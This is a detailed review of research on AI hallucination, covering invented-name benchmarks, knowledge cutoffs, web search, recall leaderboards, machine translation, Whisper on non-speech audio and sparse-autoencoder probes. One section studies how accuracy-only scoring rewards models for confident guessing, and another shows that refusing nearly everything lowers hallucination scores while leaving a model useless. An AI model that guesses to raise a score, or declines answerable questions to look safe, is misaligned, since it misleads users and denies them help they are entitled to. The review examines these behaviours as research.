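Invented names are useful for studying coverage only if models respond to them much as they do to real subjects that rarely appear in text. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with rare concepts, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common concepts, which had at least 500. They measured how often models abstained in 64 settings, each combining one of eight models, one of four question types, and either terms or names of particular things.

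Abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755) and more weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). A linear relationship accounts for about 57% of the variation in the first case and 10% in the second (the squared correlations). Models therefore seem to respond to an unfamiliar name in much the same way whether or not it refers to anything. The evidence is weaker than 64 independent observations would be, because each model contributes eight of the 64 settings.

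The correlation concerns whether models answer, not whether their answers are correct. Any specific answer about an invented battle is false, whereas an answer about an obscure real one may be right, so the hallucination rate on invented names can't be used to estimate the error rate on rare ones. Two raters also judged the invented names to be less specific than the rare real ones, which scored an average of 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.6 for the invented names. A vaguer name may make a model more likely to request context or to treat the event as real.

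The three models with the lowest hallucination rates also tended to abstain more on common real subjects, so part of their success seems to come from general caution. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero on this benchmark but would be useless. Good judgement shows in the difference between abstention on real and invented subjects, and most of the models did abstain more often on the invented ones.

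Some responses that count as abstentions also contain false statements. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses by hand, 11 (17%) included a false claim about something related. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. In one example, Qwen 3 8B correctly said that it knew of no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then described an apparently invented 2017 train derailment that had briefly grounded a Delta plane. The main figures omit these errors because they measure only whether a response abstained.

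### Events after the knowledge cutoff

A training corpus has an end date, which developers call the model's knowledge cutoff. The model has no information about later events unless someone puts it in the prompt. This can cause errors in two ways, which need different remedies.

A subject may be unfamiliar to a model because it is new. A model whose corpus ends in 2023 can't tell a real conference founded in 2025 from "Methods in Intelligent Human", one of Jung and Gonen's inventions, because neither name appears in its training text. "I have no record of this" is a correct reply to both, but "this doesn't exist" is false about the real conference. The benchmark treats both replies as abstentions. That is reasonable for invented names, but a model that scores well by denying that unfamiliar things exist would often be wrong about new ones.

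A fact may also have changed since the training cutoff. Suppose that thousands of documents name the head of a company, who resigns a month after the cutoff. A model asked who runs the company will probably give the old name with high confidence. The corpus covers the subject well, so a model that abstains only on unfamiliar subjects won't abstain here. To avoid the error, it has to take into account that companies change their leaders and that time has passed since its cutoff. It could then give the name with a date.

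Coverage is also thinner for the last few months before the cutoff. People keep writing about an election for years, so a corpus that ends a month after the election contains the first news reports but none of the later histories. Since models answer more accurately when more documents state a fact, they should make more errors about those months than about earlier years.

The best-known tests of factual recall don't measure how well a model handles recent news. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers don't change over time and that were answerable as of 2023. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also limits its recall questions to stable facts or puts the date in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" These restrictions keep the answer key valid for years.

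### What web search changes

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer and add the text they find to the prompt, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. This addresses the problem of the new company head if the search finds a current page. It can also help with rare facts, since Kandpal and colleagues found that GPT-Neo had no more trouble with rare facts than with common ones when the prompt contained the relevant paragraph.

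Search also seems to help with invented names. Jung and Gonen noticed that recent commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstained on such names after searching, probably because the search returned no matches. They did not run their benchmark with and without search, so this observation doesn't show how much search lowers the hallucination rate.

Their remaining concerns are mostly about searches that find too little. A search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model then misinterprets because it has learned so little about the subject. In languages with less text online, a search may find no pages about a real subject, which could lead the model to abstain when it should answer. Models may also have to run without web access, for privacy or safety, in hospitals and security agencies, where false statements can do great harm.

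Some questions cannot be answered from the web. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of impossible questions and questions about unlisted birthdays, which even a model with perfect search would have to decline.

Search also helps only when it is used. A program can search before every answer, but this takes extra time and money. If the model controls when to search, it has to detect that its answer might be wrong, which is hardest when it assigns high probability to an outdated fact.

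Models also make errors when they read retrieved text. A search for "Delta Air train crash" would surely return pages about plane crashes involving Delta, and a model could combine their details into an answer about a train. This hallucination would be unfaithful to the supplied text, so a user could detect it by opening the pages. It is an improvement on a hallucination produced without supplied text only for users who check.

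### Recall without search

Testers switch search off to measure what a model has learned. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), was built to be difficult, and GPT-4o and Claude each got less than half of its questions right at the time. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 prompts, made partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still appear to hallucinate 3% of the time.

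*The FACTS Leaderboard* uses questions about topics that many users ask about, with answers that Wikipedia supports. Most large corpora include Wikipedia, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from thin coverage or failed recall than from a fact missing from the training data. The researchers kept only questions that remained difficult for models, so the error rate should be well above what users would see on their ordinary questions.

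Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes more recent results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without tools.

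Its hallucination rate has an unusual denominator. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and abstentions. If $a$ is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and $h$ is this hallucination rate, then the share of questions it answers wrongly is $h(1-a)$. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

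$$\text{net score} = 100\,\bigl[a - h(1-a)\bigr]$$

Any two of these figures determine the third. The table shows how many of every 100 questions four models answered correctly and wrongly, calculated from this relationship. The figures for the two older models come from VentureBeat, which reported results on the original question set. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
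|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, yet its hallucination rate works out at about 69%. That rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, where it usually guessed. It gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 24% were wrong.

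Gemini 4 Carbon gave 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three for net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

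Gemini 4 Carbon seems to differ from Gemini 3 Pro much more in when it answers than in its knowledge. Wrong answers fell by 35 per hundred questions from the old model to the new one, while correct answers rose by only five. Partial answers and abstentions made up most of the difference. If Google had mainly filled gaps in the model's knowledge, the wrong answers should have become correct ones. The two models were tested on different question sets, but the newer set is harder for most models, which makes the fall in wrong answers more impressive.

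The launch results also suggest that how much a model knows and how readily it declines to answer when it doesn't know can vary separately. In its November 2025 announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the net score to low hallucination rates, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. It suggested that xAI's Grok 4 might rank first in accuracy because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

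Leaked questions probably don't account for the current scores. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

The main alternative to the idea that gaps in training data cause hallucinations is that developers reward models for guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that maximises its score under this rule should never abstain, because only a guess can earn a point. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

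To see how common this scoring is, they examined ten influential tests and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test, WildBench, has a language model grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking response with invented details.

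In February 2026, they tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations with four models on SimpleQA. The model answers a question twice and checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows correct and wrong answers per hundred questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give the net score without the check, first when the models weren't told about a penalty in the prompt and then when they were told that a wrong answer cancels out a correct one.

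| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 7 | 14 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones. It therefore lowered accuracy for all four models, although all four scored higher when wrong answers were subtracted from correct ones. This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy. However, the check misses a wrong answer if the model gives it twice. Such errors made up 9% to 20% of responses, and they can't be explained as random guesses that differ each time.

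Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when $L$ is 1, 75% when $L$ is 3 and 90% when $L$ is 9. Stating the penalty improved all four net scores in the table, though by only three points for Gemini 3 Pro. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the threshold rose. Since the networks and their training data stayed the same, these changes came entirely from the instructions.

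With open rubrics, the consistency check also raised the score at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of zero, though, and Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gain of one or two points at zero therefore doesn't show that the original check no longer reduces accuracy.

At the two higher penalties, every model scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Under the instructions, a penalty of 3 made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but the negative scores at that penalty mean that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct. The models either overestimated how likely they were to be right or didn't apply the threshold properly, so changing the instructions is not enough to make them abstain reliably.

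The experiment shows that scoring affects which remedies look worthwhile and that models can adjust how often they answer. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the guessing, because nobody retrained a model under a different scoring rule. Kang and colleagues did vary the reward for abstaining during training. Their results are good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show how much it contributes to any commercial model's behaviour.

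Some evaluators have started to penalise guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite a net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis includes its hallucination measure in the overall index it uses to rank models, although the balance has moved towards accuracy. In version 4 of the index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience and avoiding hallucinations each had a weight of 6.25%, VentureBeat reported. By June 2026, the weights were 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in version 5.0.1 they are 10% and 5% (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

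The effect of this change on guessing can be calculated. If the weight on accuracy is $r$ times the weight on avoiding hallucinations, replacing one abstention with a guess raises the index on average only if the guess has a probability of being right above

$$\frac{1}{r(1-a) + (1-h)}$$

For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, this threshold is 77% with equal weights and 58% with the current ones. Wrong guesses still lower the score on this part of the index, but a developer who optimises for the index now has a reason to let such a model answer when it is less certain. On parts that measure only accuracy, such as HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, a wrong guess scores the same as no answer.

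## Input experiments: noise, scrambled text and silence

Researchers have given models silence, random noise and sentences with shuffled words to see what happens when the input does little to determine the output. These inputs carry much less information than a question about an invented battle, which is clear even though it has no true answer.

Under Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used to explain GPT-4's errors on ciphers, the probability of a translation or transcript depends on how common it is in general and how well it accounts for the input. If the input would be equally likely whichever output was right, only the first factor matters. As a rough prediction, a model that has fitted its training data well should therefore produce common outputs when the input is uninformative. Always picking the most probable output exaggerates the effect. If 30% of training transcripts read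 "thank you" and every other transcript is rarer, a model that picks this way will write "thank you" for every uninformative recording.

The prediction assumes that the model's probabilities are right for the given input. Training doesn't ensure this for inputs unlike any in the corpus, so only experiments can show how a real network responds to them.

### Translations unrelated to the source

The first such experiments used machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited as Lee et al.), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues searched for small changes to a sentence that made its translation completely unrelated to the source. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on this research, they took German sentences that the system translated well, inserted one extra token and translated them again. They counted a hallucination if the new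 translation had almost no words in common with a good one.

The inserted tokens produced hallucinations for 73% of sentences when the program always took the most probable next word. The figure was 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the most probable at the end. For a very small transformer, it was 15%. The search for insertions could try more than 300 tokens at four positions in each sentence, so the 73% probably means that most sentences had a weak spot somewhere. It doesn't mean that a typical stray word ruins a translation.

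Training on sentences with inserted tokens reduced the problem considerably, but it worked best against the kinds of insertion used in training.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, connected these failures to memorisation. A model has memorised a training sentence if it translates that sentence much better than it would if the sentence had been left out of training. They reported that the more strongly a model had memorised a sentence, the more often a small change to it led to an unrelated translation. A plausible explanation is that the model had stored the sentence and its translation as a whole without learning how their parts correspond, so it had learned little that would help it translate a changed version.

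Raunak and colleagues also added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to about 160,000 training pairs. When they paired many different source sentences with the same 21 unrelated translations, the model often produced fluent translations that had nothing to do with the source. When they paired the same 21 sources with many different translations, it tended to repeat phrases instead. Scores on an ordinary test set hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

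Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, changed the kind of text rather than individual words. They trained German–English systems on medical documents and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. Bilingual raters found that 33–35% of these translations were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% on medical text. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it." A verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines." The second translation keeps the "not", but the rest is a standard warning from a medicine leaflet.

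Models hallucinate partly because they are trained to predict each word from the correct earlier words, but in use they have to continue from their own. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities a model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. If a hallucination is half as probable as the correct translation at each of the first three words and equally probable after that, it is still one-eighth as probable overall. Halving the probability at every word of a twelve-word sentence would make it only 1/4,096 as probable.

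Further training on the model's own attempts reduced hallucination. In this method, called minimum risk training, the model generates several translations and learns to favour those closest to the reference. The table shows hallucination rates on unfamiliar text for one of the two systems, by the number of partial translations that beam search kept.

| Training | 1 kept | 4 kept | 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
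| Standard | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| With minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Most of the hallucinations remained, so training on correct earlier words explains only part of them. Searching harder for the most probable translation also made hallucination worse, which suggests that the model assigned high probability to the hallucinated sentences. In the insertion experiments, by contrast, beam search helped.

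Older translation systems, which assembled sentences from counts of phrases, did about as badly as neural ones on unfamiliar text. Wang and Sennrich quote average scores of 11.8 for an older system and 11.7 for a neural one, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that the older systems mostly lost fluency, while neural ones tended to stay fluent but lose the meaning. The older systems' errors were therefore more obvious than the neural systems' hallucinations, though both came from the same gap in training data.

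These systems were small and trained on narrow collections, such as the 100,000 sentence pairs of Swiss legal text that Wang and Sennrich used for Romansh. A current general-purpose model has trained on plenty of subtitles and scripture, so their subject matter would not be out of distribution for it. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes hallucinations as much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, and hard to observe in clean input. They remained a problem mainly for languages with little training text.

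### Speech recognition on audio without speech

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, allows a cleaner test. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words Whisper outputs are hallucinated, and nobody has to judge whether they resemble a reference.

In the best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues transcribed more than 13,000 clips of real speakers from AphasiaBank, a research collection about the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they involved violence or implied false authority. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the rate was higher in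 recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity.

The rate is far higher when the audio contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of natural sounds, machine noise, artificial noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs, and "thanks for watching" made up 10.3%. Rarer outputs included "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and "subtitles by the Amara.org community".

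The sound itself had surprisingly little influence, much less than the length of the clip. Hallucination rates varied only from 31% to 49% across six broad types of sound. Barański and colleagues also cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to make clips of fixed lengths. At most 31% of the resulting hallucinations matched the text produced for the original clip.

| Length of clip | Clips with invented text | Share of these from the 30 commonest outputs |
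|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52% | 84% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 47% |
| 20 seconds | 27% | 48% |
| 30 seconds | 62% | 85% |

The 200 sounds were unusually likely to trigger hallucinations (70.5% did so at their original length), so the differences between lengths are more useful than the rates themselves. Whisper decodes audio in 30-second segments, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules it applies to longer files make the problem worse.

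The researchers also added silence or other sounds to clips of real speech. A detector found hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts for 17% of the files with silence and 21% of those with other sounds. With silence, 67.5% of the hallucinations matched a list of stock phrases, compared with 21.6% for other sounds, which mostly caused Whisper to repeat itself. This fits the idea that the least informative input leads to the most generic output, but the detector checked only for repetition and listed phrases, so it missed other invented text.

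Barański and colleagues attribute the stock phrases largely to training on video transcripts. Captions often end with a credit or thanks, and some of these probably appear over music or silence. If so, the cause is not missing data but training data that pairs silence with the wrong words, much as Raunak and colleagues paired thousands of different sentences with the same 21 translations. Adding silent clips with empty transcripts might then help, but adding more captioned video of the same kind would not.

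Some invented sentences follow the surrounding speech more closely. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations. One transcript ended with a subtitle credit. In another, an interviewee described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much," which a reader could easily mistake for something somebody had said.

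Removing non-speech audio before it reaches the model is an effective remedy. When Barański and colleagues used a program to remove everything but speech from recordings of speech mixed with other sounds, detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. Changes to the model can also work. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

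Newer recognisers than Whisper also write text for noise. In the tests in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did so for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings and FunASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system, which was trained to take account of uncertain signals. Some recognisers have learned from Whisper's transcripts and could inherit the fault, but one of them, Distil-Whisper, is less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

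### How a sparse autoencoder works

These tests don't show what happens inside the network. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a list of active units.

A layer of the language model Pythia-160m describes each token with 768 numbers, but it may represent far more than 768 concepts. It can do this if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few concepts are active at once. The autoencoder tries to recover these directions by approximating an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

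$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that unit is active (never below zero), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. For Pythia-160m, Suresh and colleagues used 24,576 units. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

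The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises activity, so most units stay at zero. If the inputs that activate a unit share an identifiable concept, researchers call the unit's direction a feature. But the training objective doesn't require units to correspond to concepts, so some may not.

A toy example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token and represents three concepts as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. An activation along one arrow identifies one concept. An unfamiliar input might instead produce an activation of the same length halfway between two arrows. This point is the sum of the two arrows, so two of the autoencoder's units can activate even if neither concept is related to the input.

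### More active units for scrambled text

Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia's activations for ordinary text. They then cut the text into pieces of fixed length, shuffled the pieces and counted the active units. The table shows the average count at four of the twelve layers.

| Layer | Original text | 30-word pieces | 6-word pieces | 2-word pieces | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
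| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words made the text less meaningful but more than doubled the number of concepts it activated at layer 9, adding 81. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the network imposes familiar structure on disordered input, which they call "conceptual wandering".

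The increase is large and steady, but it has other possible explanations. In ordinary text, the network may combine several words into one idea, such as "New York City". Shuffling breaks up such phrases, so the layer may have to represent each word separately or keep more possible continuations open. The results for 30-word pieces support this explanation. Shuffling those pieces destroys a document's argument but leaves most phrases intact, and it added only four units at layer 9.

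The toy example suggests another explanation, that the autoencoder needs more units simply because it never trained on activations like these. Measuring how accurately it copies them could test this. Suresh and colleagues report that the layer 9 autoencoder captured 81% of the variance for ordinary text, but they give no figure for shuffled text.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when they shuffled patches of photographs, but the effect was much smaller. The count at the most affected layer rose by about 4%, from 966 to 1,004.

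The researchers trained autoencoders on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of random pixels, then looked for the real photographs that activated each unit most. For many units, these photographs shared a clear subject, such as sharks, elephants or carved pumpkins. Some units could also change CLIP's output. When the researchers added such a unit's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated images, CLIP gave all 32 the label for that unit's subject.

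The noise experiment used CLIP's image network, which produces no text, and the researchers didn't score any output for the shuffled text. Both experiments measured internal activity, so they can explain hallucinations only if that activity leads to false outputs.

### From internal activity to false summaries

To make this connection, Suresh and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). They recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 autoencoder units while Gemma processed the prompt. They then used a linear method to compress these values into four weighted sums and predict the score from them.

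On articles not used to fit the method, units at layer 11 explained about 27% of the variance in the scores. They also predicted whether a score was above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Units at layer 18 did no better than chance. Gemma's representation of an article in the middle of the network therefore partly predicts how unfaithful the summary will be, before the model generates any of it.

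But these were ordinary articles, not scrambled or noisy ones, and the prediction was based on which units were active, not how many. A unit that responds to football transfers could help the prediction just because Gemma summarises such stories badly. Length could matter too, because a longer article gives every unit more chances to reach a high value. The scrambling result would bear more directly on hallucination if articles that activated more units also led to worse summaries. For images, Suresh and colleagues did test whether the number of active units predicted that CLIP would mislabel a photograph. The AUROC was 0.65 for normal images and 0.61 for shuffled ones, which indicates a weak relationship.

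The researchers then set the ten units that mattered most for the prediction to zero while Gemma processed the articles. Among the 252 summaries with the highest scores, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because they changed the network and the output improved.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The summaries were selected for scores close to the maximum, so almost any disturbance that changed their wording would probably lower the average. Suppressing ten random units would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance alone, but the paper reports no such control. The mean after suppression is still 0.72, so most of the problem remains.

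The score also reflects faults other than made-up content. One published example is a summary that calls a teenager's story a reminder to stay positive in the face of adversity. Its listed faults are that it is vague and doesn't mention his illness. With the ten units suppressed, Gemma named the disease and gave details of his life, and the score fell by 0.74. The new summary is better, but the original was more uninformative than false.

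### Autoencoders on random networks

The noise experiment may reveal nothing about the network if autoencoders find meaningful units too easily. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each unit, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted which tokens activated it. In many cases, the scores were close to those for trained models, although the random networks had learned nothing.

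As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input with a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. High scores therefore seem to depend on regularities in the input, such as which word is present, and a random network can preserve these. Units in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while units in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

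Their result doesn't explain CLIP's shark and pumpkin units, which are far more abstract than single tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant comparison. The researchers used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's output.

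If the same is true of CLIP, directions that depend little on the noise could still sort photographs by subject, because CLIP has learned to organise photographs that way. The shark unit would then be evidence only that CLIP represents sharks, which is already accepted, and not that it detects them in random pixels. Suresh and colleagues could test this by applying their two criteria to random directions. The requirement that a direction push all 32 images to its own label is strict, so random directions might well fail it.

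Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, missing nearly all the rare ones. An unusual input may therefore activate features that the autoencoder never learned and can describe only as mixtures of more common ones.

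Chance also affects which units an autoencoder finds. Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders on noise, each from a different random starting point, and the overlap between their units fell from 35% in the first layers to 14% in the middle ones. They took the drop as further evidence of wandering. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only the random starting point differed. The two studies measured overlap on different networks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the second study shows that overlap can be low without noisy input.

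In Whisper, the internal measurements match the false output more closely. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, examined Whisper's audio encoder and changed its activations while it ran on non-speech sounds. Guiding the changes with autoencoder units cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% in large-v3, and from 72.6% to 14.1% in a smaller version, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The starting rate for large-v3 is more than twice the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues measured, so these test sounds or settings were evidently harder.

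Aparin and colleagues' experiment with Whisper combines uninformative input, invented text and an intervention. They also found that simple linear rules could extract information related to hallucination from the model's activations, especially in the deeper layers. They tried changing the activations directly as well, without autoencoder units, so their detection results don't depend on those units being real concepts. Whisper's internal state on non-speech audio contains usable warning signs, even though its decoder often writes a sentence anyway.

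## Inside the network: from encoded prompt to decoded answer

Whisper has an encoder that turns audio into vectors and a decoder that writes text from them. In a network like this, it makes sense to ask which part caused a false sentence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists faulty encoding and faulty decoding among the causes of hallucination. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) repeats this list in a discussion of large language models, although most chatbots have no separate encoder.

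### What faulty encoding and decoding mean

Ji and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that translate, summarise or turn tables into sentences. They call encoding faulty when the encoder has learned wrong correlations from its training data, so its vectors misrepresent the source text. They call decoding faulty when the decoder attends to the wrong part of the encoded source and mixes up two similar people or things, or when the program picks an unlikely token because it chooses partly at random.

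One of their examples is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, although the source article gives 2019. The encoder may have failed to connect the date with the approval, or the decoder may have attended to the wrong words, but the summary alone doesn't show which.

The survey also attributes hallucination to training data in which the output contains information that the input doesn't support. In WikiBio, which pairs fact boxes from Wikipedia with the first sentences of the articles, 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the box. A system trained on such pairs can learn to add unsupported details. But hallucination persisted even when the pairs matched closely, so Ji and colleagues also look for causes in the network.

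Llama, GPT-2 and most current chatbots are decoder-only models, in which a single stack of layers processes both the prompt and the answer. In these models, "encoding" can mean building vectors for the prompt's tokens, but some researchers also use the word for storing a fact in the network's weights during training. "Decoding" usually means turning the last vector into probabilities and picking a token. Neither word clearly covers the step in between, in which the network retrieves the stored fact and moves it to the position where the answer begins.

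Even where the terms fit, they identify where an error occurs but not what causes it. A network trained on few examples of a name will probably represent it badly, so faulty encoding may result from thin coverage rather than be a separate cause.

### How a question passes through the layers

A decoder-only model answers the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" in roughly four steps:

1. The tokeniser cuts the question into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each.
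2. Early layers combine the parts of the name in the vector at its last token and add stored information about him.
3. Attention in later layers copies the relevant attribute, basketball, from there to the final position.
4. The model turns the final vector into probabilities, and the program picks a token.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this account on Google's Gemma 2 models using activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt about a well-known entity and saved its activations. They then ran it on a prompt about an unknown entity, replaced one activation with the saved version, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first answer. If the replacement restores that answer, the activation carries information the model needs to produce it.

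The results matched the four steps. Early attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) merged the name into its last token. Later heads extracted attributes from that token and moved them to the final position. The pattern held for several entity types and for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps.

### Tokens that training barely touched

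The first step can fail if one of the tokens hardly ever appeared in training. Developers usually build the tokeniser on a smaller collection of text than they later use to train the model. A common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges two neighbouring tokens into a longer one and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and one for "TheNitrome". The second almost never occurs, because the tokeniser merges it with "Fan".

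*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find such tokens from a model's weights. In models with separate input and output vectors, training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears in the training text. Otherwise the vector stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method gradually reduces all weights.

The output side also leaves a trace. To score token $i$, the model multiplies its output vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ by the final vector $\mathbf{h}$. If the token is not the correct next one, a simple training step changes its output vector as follows:

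$$\mathbf{e}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_i - \eta\, p_i\, \mathbf{h}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability and $\eta$ is the step size. The output vectors of tokens that are never correct therefore all move in much the same direction, away from the model's typical final vector. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by how closely their output vectors aligned with those of tokens known to be unused.

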